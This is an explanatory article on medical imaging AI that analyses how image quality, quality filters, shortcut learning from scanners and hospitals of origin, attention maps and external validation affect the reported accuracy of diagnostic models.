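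Age has a similar effect, because cataracts are more common in older people. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on photographs from 202,886 visits to a London screening service. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that the systems did worse in the oldest group, probably because of poorer images. Human graders also did worse with older patients. In records from two London services, the first grader referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with the most advanced form of the disease, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

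A lower AUC on poor images therefore reflects differences in the patients as well as in image quality. If patients with poor images have more advanced disease, it may be easier to detect, and the comparison will understate the harm from poor quality. If they have several eye diseases at once, the comparison may overstate the harm. Poor images can also show disease less often than good ones. In the drusen test, the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 14% of the poor photographs showed drusen, against 30% of the good ones. The paper does not discuss this difference.

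### A keratitis model that seemed unaffected

Hanif, Prajna and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Deep Learning Classification* that their model performed at expert level whatever the image quality. The model estimated whether keratitis, an infection of the cornea (the clear front surface of the eye), was bacterial, fungal or both, and laboratory tests supplied the reference standard. Two trained graders checked 438 photographs of 164 patients at an Indian eye hospital for five faults.

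The AUC was 0.83 on both sharp and out-of-focus photographs. It was higher when the camera flash left a reflection over the infected area (0.90, against 0.80 without one) and when an eyelid covered part of the cornea (0.93, against 0.83 when it did not). No doctors diagnosed these photographs, so the claim of expert-level performance is based on comparison with earlier studies.

The images probably varied too little to test the claim. A single trained photographer took them all with a good camera and standard lighting, and retook each photograph until at least one was high quality. Only 68 were out of focus, 33 had an eyelid in the way and 20 were overexposed. Of the out-of-focus photographs, 14 showed bacterial infections. The confidence interval for the AUC on the out-of-focus photographs runs from 0.72 to 0.91, so a substantial drop in performance is possible. The researchers acknowledge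 that they had few poor photographs and plan to repeat the test with amateurs using smartphones.

The AUC calculation is a further problem. The model gave each photograph two probabilities, one for bacteria and one for fungi, and the researchers pooled both sets into one AUC. About 85% of the photographs showed fungal infections. A program that ignored the photographs and always gave fungi a high probability and bacteria a low one would have a pooled AUC equal to the share of photographs with fungal infections. That share was 0.93 among photographs with a reflection and 0.81 among those without, close to the model's pooled AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80. The apparent benefit of reflections may therefore come entirely from the mix of infections. The model did extract some information from the photographs, because its separate AUCs were 0.85 for fungi and 0.79 for bacteria, but the paper does not break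 those down by image quality.

The mix of infections does not explain the result for eyelids, since the fungal share was about 85% whether or not an eyelid was in the way. Hanif and colleagues suggest that some image faults indicate severity, because a large ulcer is harder to photograph without a reflection and a patient in pain struggles to keep the eye open.

Other work on the cornea suggests image quality does matter. The review *Artificial intelligence for assessing and monitoring microbial keratitis* describes a model whose AUC was 0.959 on photographs from a slit lamp, the microscope eye doctors use, and 0.853 on uncropped smartphone photographs. Another model in the review reached 0.967 on smartphone photographs, so models can also perform well on phone images. In *Comparison of deep learning systems and cornea specialists in detecting corneal diseases*, specialists outperformed a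 model trained only on high-quality images when both judged poor-quality ones. Ong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since developed software to grade the quality of keratitis photographs.

### What a quality filter costs

A filter improves the model's results on the images that remain, but the patients whose images it rejects still need a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and 20% of the photographs are ungradable, roughly the share in the ultra-widefield collection. If quality is unrelated to disease, 20 sick and 180 healthy patients have ungradable photographs. Among the other 800 patients, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 72 of the 80 who are sick and 72 of the 720 who are healthy.

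| Treatment of ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 90% | 90% | 144 of 800 | 8 of 80 |
| Counted as negative | 72% | 92% | 144 | 28 |
| All referred to a doctor | 92% | 72% | 344 | 8 |
| Half retaken successfully, the rest referred | 91% | 81% | 262 | 9 |

A study that excludes ungradable photographs reports the results in the first row, which don't describe any real clinic. Counting those photographs as negative misses 28 sick patients, and referring every patient with an ungradable photograph more than doubles the number of referrals. Retaking photographs reduces missed cases and extra referrals, but only when a second attempt can fix the fault.

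How ungradable photographs are handled matters more if sick patients are more likely to have them. Suppose 40 of the 200 ungradable photographs belong to sick patients instead of 20, and the model's sensitivity on gradable photographs is still 90%. Counting the ungradable photographs as negative gives a sensitivity of 54%. Referring all the patients who have them gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 74%.

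Li and colleagues published counts that allow the same calculation with real images. In Inner Mongolia, 317 of 2,960 images (11%) were of poor quality, but these included 45 of the 201 images (22%) that showed thinning or tears at the retina's edge. Without a quality filter, the disease model had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 94.6%. On the good images alone, these rose to 96.2% and 97.6%, the figures the paper reports for the model with its filter.

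If a filter rejected exactly those 317 images and the clinic treated them as negative, sensitivity would be about 75%, worse than with no filter. If the clinic instead referred them all, sensitivity would be 97% and specificity 88%. Compared with no filter, it would find 21 more images with the disease but raise about 183 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since an untreated retinal tear can lead to blindness, but the improved accuracy on good images does not account for these extra false alarms.

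Filters also reject some good images. Out of 800, Li and colleagues' filter would wrongly reject 10 to 27, depending on the hospital. DeepFundus, which had a specificity of 84% in its national test, would reject about 126. Withholding the model's answer when its confidence is low has a similar drawback, because somebody still has to examine those patients.

Studies differ in how they count ungradable images, which makes their results hard to compare. Rudnicka and colleagues counted any photograph that a system could not assess as positive, because it would go to a human grader. Among people with no diabetic retinopathy, the eight systems' false positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, including both wrong readings and unreadable photographs. In that programme a false positive takes a few minutes of a grader's time, which is much less of a burden than a hospital visit. Eyes On Eyecare (2025)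 describes a meta-analysis of one such system, EyeArt, with a pooled sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 81%. The underlying studies reported and handled ungradable images inconsistently, so the pooled specificity may not apply to a given clinic.

### Training on poor images

Instead of rejecting poor images, developers can train the model on them. Liu and colleagues built four training sets of equal size for each of three eye conditions, with different proportions of excellent, adequate and inadequate photographs. Adequate photographs had noticeable faults, but every sign of the disease could still be graded. In general, models performed best when the mix in their training set was most similar to that in the test set. For diabetic retinopathy, one mix gave the highest or joint highest sensitivity with all three types of network. With one type, the model trained on that mix found every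 case, while the model trained on the weakest mix found 67.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 40 diseased photographs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The skin cancer models seem to contradict this. With the same number of training images and the same balance of diagnoses, the model trained on images from mixed devices did worse than the one trained on images from a single type of camera, even on poor-quality images. Oloruntoba and colleagues conclude that uniform training images help a model generalise. But the two training sets came from different collections, which may also have differed in their patients and in the accuracy of their labels. Varied training images also help less than images deliberately matched to those the model will be used on. Kuo and colleagues altered their training X-rays to suit smartphone photographs, whereas the mixed skin images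 were not chosen to resemble those taken by Danish family doctors.

Software can also try to repair a poor image. *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening* describes a system that enhances flawed retina photographs of newborns, and reports that this significantly improved diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina's blood vessels in babies born early. Enhancement can correct dim lighting but cannot recover a part of the retina that an eyelid covered.

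## When the way a record was made gives away the diagnosis

Even sharp, correctly labelled images can produce a model that fails elsewhere if staff recorded sick and healthy patients differently. Radiographers usually bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who cannot stand and send the others to a fixed detector. The choice of machine leaves traces in the image, such as the patient's posture or a printed label. A classifier can use these traces as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as in the earlier example of better-lit photographs for suspected cellulitis.

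### A model that reads only the machine type

Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it in a hospital's archive had a portable X-ray. A model that flags every portable image and clears the rest would have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity without using any information about the lungs.

Consider a model that uses only the type of machine, where 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients had the portable one. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. In 64% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.8), only the sick patient had the portable machine, and the model ranks the two correctly. In 4%, only the healthy patient had it, and the model ranks them wrongly. In the other 32%, both had the same type of machine, so they tie. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. For any yes-or-no feature, the AUC is ½ + (*a* −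 *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the shares of sick and healthy patients who have the feature.

In an emergency department where everyone gets the portable machine, *a* and *b* are both 1. The model flags every patient, with zero specificity and an AUC of 0.5. Internal validation does not reveal this failure, because the held-out patients have the same 80–20 split.

Real models usually mix a shortcut with genuine signal. For example, the bell-curve score from the statistics section has an AUC of 0.92 by itself. The best way to add machine type is to raise the score by 0.69 for a portable image and lower it by 0.69 for any other. On the archive, this lifts the AUC to 0.96, and sensitivity and specificity are both 89% at a threshold of 1. In the all-portable department, every score goes up by 0.69, so the AUC returns to 0.92. At the same threshold, sensitivity rises to 95% but specificity falls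 to 62%, so false alarms more than triple.

That is the mild case, because it assumes the model has fully learned the lung findings. Once the model has used machine type to reduce its training loss, learning to detect faint shadows lowers the loss less, so it may learn them poorly. Its AUC in the emergency department could then be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.92.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

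*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) made this problem widely known in radiology. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

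A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of the 0.931 came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections but only 20% of the others, so the formula above gives an AUC of about 0.86 for a model that ranks patients by hospital alone. Zech and colleagues ran that model and measured 0.861.

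A second network, trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that radiographers place in the corner of the image to show left or right.

To isolate the effect, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

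| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The fall in its Indiana score is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. The original network, trained on both hospitals, did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725), though those intervals overlap too. Pooling the hospitals may therefore have helped the model while making its internal score far too optimistic.

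Labelling added to the imbalance because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. Part of the difference between the hospitals therefore came from how people and software recorded disease.

The same risk exists within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Here the shortcut would have helped little in predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but nearly all the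 portable images came from there, so the department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In early 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the source perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained a detector the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their 408 positive X-rays came mainly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH hospital. The detector's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from these sources but 0.76 on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

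The researchers then trained a network on the Valencian images. They expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region and the same research team had published both sets. The result was no better, with an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first dataset. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets were collected in different periods.

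The researchers checked two other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models lost as much accuracy, so the size of the network did not cause it. Figures in papers probably show more obvious disease than ordinary positive cases do, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

### Pooled collections in 2026

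Developers can still easily make the same mistake, because public collections often contain only sick patients. Dadrast and Usefi (2026) made it deliberately in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*. They trained two networks on breast MRI slices, taking every slice with a tumour from a Duke University collection and every tumour-free slice from fastMRI, a collection made for research on faster scanning. They then tested both on slices from a third, multi-hospital collection. Half of the test slices contained tumours, and the networks' accuracy was 50% and 53%. Both flagged more than 99% of the tumour slices, but the published figures imply that they also flagged 99% and 94% of the tumour-free ones.

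They then retrained the networks on both kinds of slice from both collections, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose to 85% and 89%, and false alarms fell to roughly a quarter of the tumour-free slices. The mixing was only partial, because Duke still supplied 84% of the tumour slices and 29% of the others. Predicting tumours from the collection alone would therefore have given an AUC of 0.78 on the training data. The link between collection and tumour was evidently weak enough for the networks to learn something about tumours. The greater variety of the added slices may also explain some of the gain. All the figures are for single slices, so accuracy per patient is unknown.

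The evidence from mammography is less clear. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with 5,997 exams from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious. They used a network already trained on mammograms and trained only its final layer. Because so few exams were suspicious, they added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, a collection of scanned films, or both.

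| Abnormal cases added to the Newfoundland training data | AUC on the same Newfoundland test images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.737 |
| Chinese collection | 0.644 |
| Scanned films | 0.640 |
| Both | 0.620 |

With both collections added, sensitivity fell from 66% to 53% and specificity did not change. The statistical tests treated the four images from each exam as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are. The test set also probably held only about 30 suspicious exams.

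Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the loss largely to the origin of the images. When they trained the final layer to identify which collection an image came from instead of the diagnosis, its AUC was 0.9998, even though the same software had cropped every image and standardised its brightness. But another of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tested the models on a mixed set in which all the normal cases came from Newfoundland and some of the abnormal cases came from the outside collections. Because every outside image was abnormal, a classifier that relied on origin should have done extremely well there, as the pooled pneumonia model did, but the AUCs were only about 0.65. The experiment shows that the added cases did harm, but not why.

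### How to test for a shortcut

The simplest test needs no images. Developers count how many sick and healthy patients came from each hospital, department or machine, and calculate the AUC of predicting the diagnosis from that source alone. If it is 0.86, a model's AUC of 0.93 is much weaker evidence that the model can detect the disease than it first appears.

A second test checks whether a classifier can identify the source from the image. Developers keep the same images and the same split by patient, replace each diagnosis with the name of the source, and train a classifier on those labels. They then compare its accuracy with always guessing the most common source. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, applied this test to the internal features of six networks trained to sort 7,216 brain MRI images into three tumour types and no tumour. The images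 came from a public compilation of older collections, one of which supplied 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images. For tumour images from two of the collections, the source could be identified from the features with 82.3% to 86.4% accuracy, depending on the network. Always guessing the larger collection would have been right 71.4% of the time.

That trace is real but much weaker than the near-perfect results for chest X-rays and mammograms. Even a perfect result shows only that a shortcut is available. To learn whether the diagnostic model uses it, developers have to alter the images and see how the output changes.

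One alteration is to mask the diseased area, or the whole organ, and run the model on what is left. If the model relies on the masked area, its accuracy should drop to chance. When Asare blanked out the brain, the accuracy of six networks dropped from about 95% to between 26% and 40%, where chance is 25%. Blanking out everything except the brain lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, so these networks relied mainly on the brain. Yet when Asare trained simple classifiers on images with the brain removed, they classified 84% to 89% of the test images correctly. The background therefore contained a lot of diagnostic information, but the six networks made little use of it.

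Masking has limitations. The edge of the blanked area still shows the size and shape of the brain. A network that was never trained on images with blanked areas may fail for that reason alone. The scanner can also affect how the tissue itself appears, through differences in contrast or sharpness that remain after the background is removed.

Swapping is more direct. The tester exchanges the backgrounds, or one suspect part, of an image of a sick patient and one of a healthy patient, then runs the model on both again. Any pasted patch can disturb a network, so the tester also swaps many random patches of the same size for comparison. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches. The marker from the positive image raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the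 negative patient from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap cut the model's estimated odds for the positive patient by a factor of almost 300. Both changes were far larger than those from random patches. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the estimated odds several hundredfold.

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with a purple pen before removing it, so ink can become a sign of cancer in an archive of skin images. In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without pen marks and ran a commercial skin cancer classifier on both versions. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and 58 with it. When the marks were cropped out of the pictures, it classified 97% of the benign moles correctly.

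Balancing by device removes the advantage of a shortcut. The simpler way is to calculate the AUC separately for each machine. A model that uses only the machine type then drops from 0.80 to 0.5 in both groups. The pooled pneumonia model dropped from 0.931 to 0.805 and 0.733 when Zech and colleagues scored each hospital alone. The more thorough way is to retrain on a sample in which the disease is equally common on every machine. When pneumonia was equally common at each training hospital, the model had nearly the same AUC at those hospitals (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732).

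Balancing discards data. In an archive of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients with the 80–20 split, only 100 sick patients were imaged on the fixed machine and only 100 healthy ones on the portable, so a sample with equal numbers in all four groups keeps 400 of the 1,000 patients. Developers also can't balance factors they don't know about. If someone has stripped the camera model from the files, or nobody has noticed that one department stores its images inverted, balancing will not remove the shortcut.

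### What an attention map can prove

Many papers present an attention map as evidence that a model relies on signs of the disease. The map, also called a saliency map or heat map, colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on the model's output.

Maps are useful for raising suspicion about what a model relies on. DeGrave and colleagues' maps often highlighted the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which doctors routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers then swapped the markers and confirmed that they affected the models' output. The university's news article (Allen School (2021)) reported that the models ignored clinically significant signs, but the maps do not support that, because they sometimes highlighted the lungs as well.

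A map that highlights the lungs proves much less. In the pneumonia study, nearly three-quarters of the regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces that widespread may come from image processing or file compression, and they lie over the lungs too. The map therefore shows which regions influenced the model, but not whether it responded to pneumonia or to the hospital's equipment.

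Asare measured how well maps match the location of the disease. Experts had outlined the tumour in 165 of the test images, where it filled 1.6% of the image on average. Depending on the network and the mapping method, the map's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 0% to 25.5% of those images, although the networks classified about 95% of all test images correctly. The maps passed a standard check by changing when Asare replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, so they reflected something about the networks, but seldom where the tumour was.

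A tidy map also did not identify the more reliable network. One of the six networks placed about a third of its map's weight in the outer tenth of the picture, which is mostly empty background, yet it was the most accurate on images from another collection, at 95%. A network that placed less than 1% of its map's weight in that area dropped to 86% on the same images.

### When the signal is real clinical information

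Doctors use a portable X-ray for a patient who is too ill to stand, so a portable image is evidence of serious illness. A doctor would take that into account, and it seems wasteful to forbid a model from using it.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from laboratory tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict whether each would be alive three years later. For each type of test, they compared how well the result and the timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the time since any earlier test. Timing or result improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone for 174 types of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

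Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 a.m. test had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 p.m. did better, even with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of a test reflects their concern. The study measured survival rather than diagnosis, and used deliberately simple models and data from 2001 to 2006. But Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar pattern among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those with severe illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest.

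Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat these effects as noise, because they carry information found nowhere else in the record. They also concede that a survival model built on them might work only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. As with the missing-value markers described earlier, the signal transfers only if staff order tests for the same reasons. If another hospital routinely draws blood from every inpatient at 4 a.m., the hour carries almost no information about a patient there. Even in Boston, part of the link between the hour and survival arose because the hour separated inpatients from everyone else.

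Some shortcuts work across hospitals but are still useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues use the example of pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a model can score well at any hospital by detecting the tube. In an emergency department, that model would miss the cases it is meant to find, because those patients have not been treated yet. A model that gives every bedside X-ray a high pneumonia score is little better, since its score mostly reflects what the doctor already knew.

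External validation is also a weaker safeguard when a shortcut works at the second hospital. If that hospital divides its patients between portable and fixed machines in the same 80–20 way, the model that uses only the machine type has an AUC of 0.80 there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and these networks kept AUCs of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, shortcuts may explain part of even the COVID-19 detectors' modest external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70.

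Developers can measure how much a model gains from the way staff made the record. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors test sicker patients more often and uses control analyses to estimate how much the pattern of testing adds to the predictions. Developers who want to use such information can enter it as a separate input alongside the image or test result. A hospital that X-rays everyone at the bedside can then see that this input never varies and drop or recalibrate it, which is much harder when the information is only in the pixels.

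## Retrospective tests on other hospitals' data

A shortcut that works at only one hospital stops helping when researchers run the unchanged model on another hospital's records. Most external validation is retrospective. Researchers download a public archive or ask a partner hospital for old records, then compare the model's accuracy on those records with its accuracy on data from its original source. This is inexpensive and uses real records. But the second archive differs from the first in many ways at once, and whoever assembles it decides which records are good enough to include.

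### What the reviews found

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of image-reading algorithms tested on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on that data than in their developers' own tests, and about a quarter of the 86 lost 0.10 or more in performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review whose outside tests date mostly from 2018 and 2019, gives similar figures. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and in 60 of the 77 the loss was 10% or less.

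These averages are weak evidence about any particular model. The outside datasets were usually smaller than the developers' own, and researchers may not publish a model that fails. A model can also do well because the test is easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes an outside test on a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues advise caution whenever a model does better on outside data than on its developers' own, since the outside data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training.

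Reviews since 2022 give little sign that the pattern has changed. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external results, and found only six. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03. The review emphasises larger losses of specificity, up to 24 percentage points, but only one study in its table shows a large loss. In that study, a model for neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients, only 50 of whom had no fracture. In the three other studies that gave both measures, specificity fell by one point in one and rose in two.

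Outside radiology, performance on another hospital's data depends heavily on the model's input. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists models that maintained their performance on brain scans from another hospital, including one whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2%. The AUCs of two models that detect Parkinson's from a person's voice fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on an eye cancer, all three models tested on outside data had AUCs close to or above their internal ones.

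The averages can also hide how unpredictable a single outside test is. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pooled 20 studies with only internal tests and nine with external ones. Pooled sensitivity was 92% for the internal tests and 90% for the external ones, but the prediction interval for the external tests, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 32% to 99%. In the heart-sound study *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine deep networks had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90 on internal tests but diverged sharply on two outside datasets. Two simpler models had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32 on one of those datasets, which means they ranked healthy hearts above diseased ones more often than not.

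### Four chest X-ray collections tested against one another

A more controlled approach is to train the same networks on each of several collections and test them on the others. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with seven network designs and four public collections, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH hospital and Spain. They used only X-rays with the beam entering from behind, so posture and portable machines cannot explain the results. The table shows AUCs for the design that had the best internal AUC on three of the four collections. Each figure is an average over five diseases and the label "no finding".

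| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on NIH | Tested on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Stanford | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Spain | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The network trained in Boston did no better than chance anywhere else. That is a far larger drop than those in the reviews, and a worse result than that of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, whose AUCs in Indiana stayed between 0.64 and 0.82. An enlarged heart looks much the same in Boston and in Spain, so a fall to chance suggests a cause more basic than a difference in patients. Rafferty and Rajan note that each collection was shrunk and adjusted for contrast in its own way before release, but they did not test whether standardising the images would help. A separate network identified which collection each image came from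 with almost perfect accuracy, so the images also contained cues that a diagnostic network could use as shortcuts.

They conclude that the pair of training and test collections affects performance more than the network design does. Their results only partly support this. Of the seven designs trained on Stanford images, the worst had an AUC of 0.54 on the Spanish images and the best had 0.88, higher than the 0.82 it had on Stanford's. They trained each design once per collection, so some of the spread may come from the random numbers used to start training.

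The threshold often failed even where the ranking survived. The researchers chose each threshold on the home collection and kept it for the outside tests. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.91 at home and 0.88 in Spain, but its specificity fell from 76% to 18% while its sensitivity rose from 81% to 98%. It flagged nearly everyone. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a new threshold would bring both rates to about 80%. On Boston images the same network had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1%. (The paper's text swaps those two figures, but its results table has them the right way round.)

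Two radiologists then checked the labels of 120 images from Boston and 120 from Stanford, 20 for each label. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the Boston labels and with 49% and 50% of the Stanford labels. For pneumonia, agreement was between 15% and 45%. Many of the errors came from the labelling software. For example, it marked pneumonia as present when the report said there was nothing to suggest it. In 64 of the 70 Stanford images where at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, the original report supported the radiologist.

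The sample had as many rare labels as common ones, so these results do not show that half of the labels in the collections are false. The radiologists accepted at least 80% of the Boston "no finding" labels, which are by far the most numerous. Weighting each label by its frequency in the study's Boston images raises average agreement to about 71%. The radiologists also contradicted each other on about a fifth of the images.

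Label errors probably do not explain the collapse in performance between collections either. Boston and Stanford used the same labelling software, so their labels should share many of the same mistakes, but the networks transferred between them about as badly as between any other pair.

### Stroke type on CT scans

*Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization and Orthogonal-Focal Loss* (Uyar, 2026) trained networks on CT slices from Turkish hospitals to decide whether a stroke came from a blocked artery (ischaemic) or a bleed (haemorrhagic). The distinction is urgent because a clot-dissolving drug can help a patient with a blocked artery but can kill one with a bleed. In internal cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, the best network reached an F1 score of 95.5%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 100% is perfect. On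 1,874 slices from three outside collections, four networks scored between 58% and 62%.

Even the network with the highest of those outside scores performed poorly. It identified 58% of the ischaemic slices and 71% of the haemorrhagic ones, so it classified about 62.5% of all slices correctly. A program that labelled every slice ischaemic would have been correct on 63.5%.

Uyar attributes the fall mainly to noise from unfamiliar scanners, which the networks supposedly mistook for the bright patches that blood leaves on a CT scan. The test cannot confirm this, because all 1,190 ischaemic slices came from one collection and all 684 haemorrhagic slices from two others. If the ischaemic collection stored its images slightly brighter, or contained mostly early strokes, which barely show on CT, the networks would make the same mistakes without any noise. Testing them on ischaemic and haemorrhagic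 slices from the same scanner would settle the matter.

Uyar kept only slices in which an expert had outlined a lesion, to avoid scoring the networks on slices that show nothing. This probably made the task easier, because in clinical use a person or a program would first have to find those slices.

Some of the loss appeared before the networks were tested on images from other hospitals. For the simpler task of detecting any stroke, they scored about 95% in cross-validation but about 88% on 200 new images from the same Turkish source, where they missed 12 to 14 of the 70 strokes. The cross-validation score was therefore probably too optimistic, and comparing it with a score on outside data exaggerates the effect of moving to new hospitals.

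### Emergency X-rays checked against CT

CT scans are a better reference standard than radiologists' reports, and many injured or breathless patients in emergency departments have one soon after their X-ray. Two studies of commercial software used CT as the reference. Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, tested one product on 1,400 trauma patients in Melbourne who were X-rayed lying flat. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested another on 920 patients at a Turkish emergency department, excluding portable X-rays and keeping only those taken with the beam entering from behind.

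The table gives sensitivity for the findings in the Turkish study, and Melbourne's sensitivity for the three findings that roughly match. The two studies define "collapsed lung" slightly differently.

| Finding | Turkey, software | Turkey, emergency doctor | Melbourne, software | Melbourne, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 91% | 51% | 39% | 33% |
| Rib fracture | 77% | 47% | 41% | 32% |
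| Collapsed lung | 58% | 56% | 36% | 11% |
| Fluid around the lung | 82% | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Any lung opacity | 76% | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Consolidation or infiltration | 75% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nodule or mass | 63% | 33% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 58% | 54% | Not tested | Not tested |

Part of the gap between Turkey and Melbourne is probably due to the Melbourne patients being X-rayed lying down. Gipson and colleagues suspect this, and the radiologists in Melbourne missed more than an emergency doctor did in Turkey, which suggests that the Melbourne images were harder for everyone. But the size of the gap depends on the finding. For collapsed lung, sensitivity was 45 points lower in Melbourne for the human readers and 22 points lower for the software, perhaps because the radiologists did not think it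 worth reporting in trauma patients. For the other two findings, the software's sensitivity fell far more than the human readers' did, by 36 points against 14 for rib fracture and 52 against 18 for pneumothorax.

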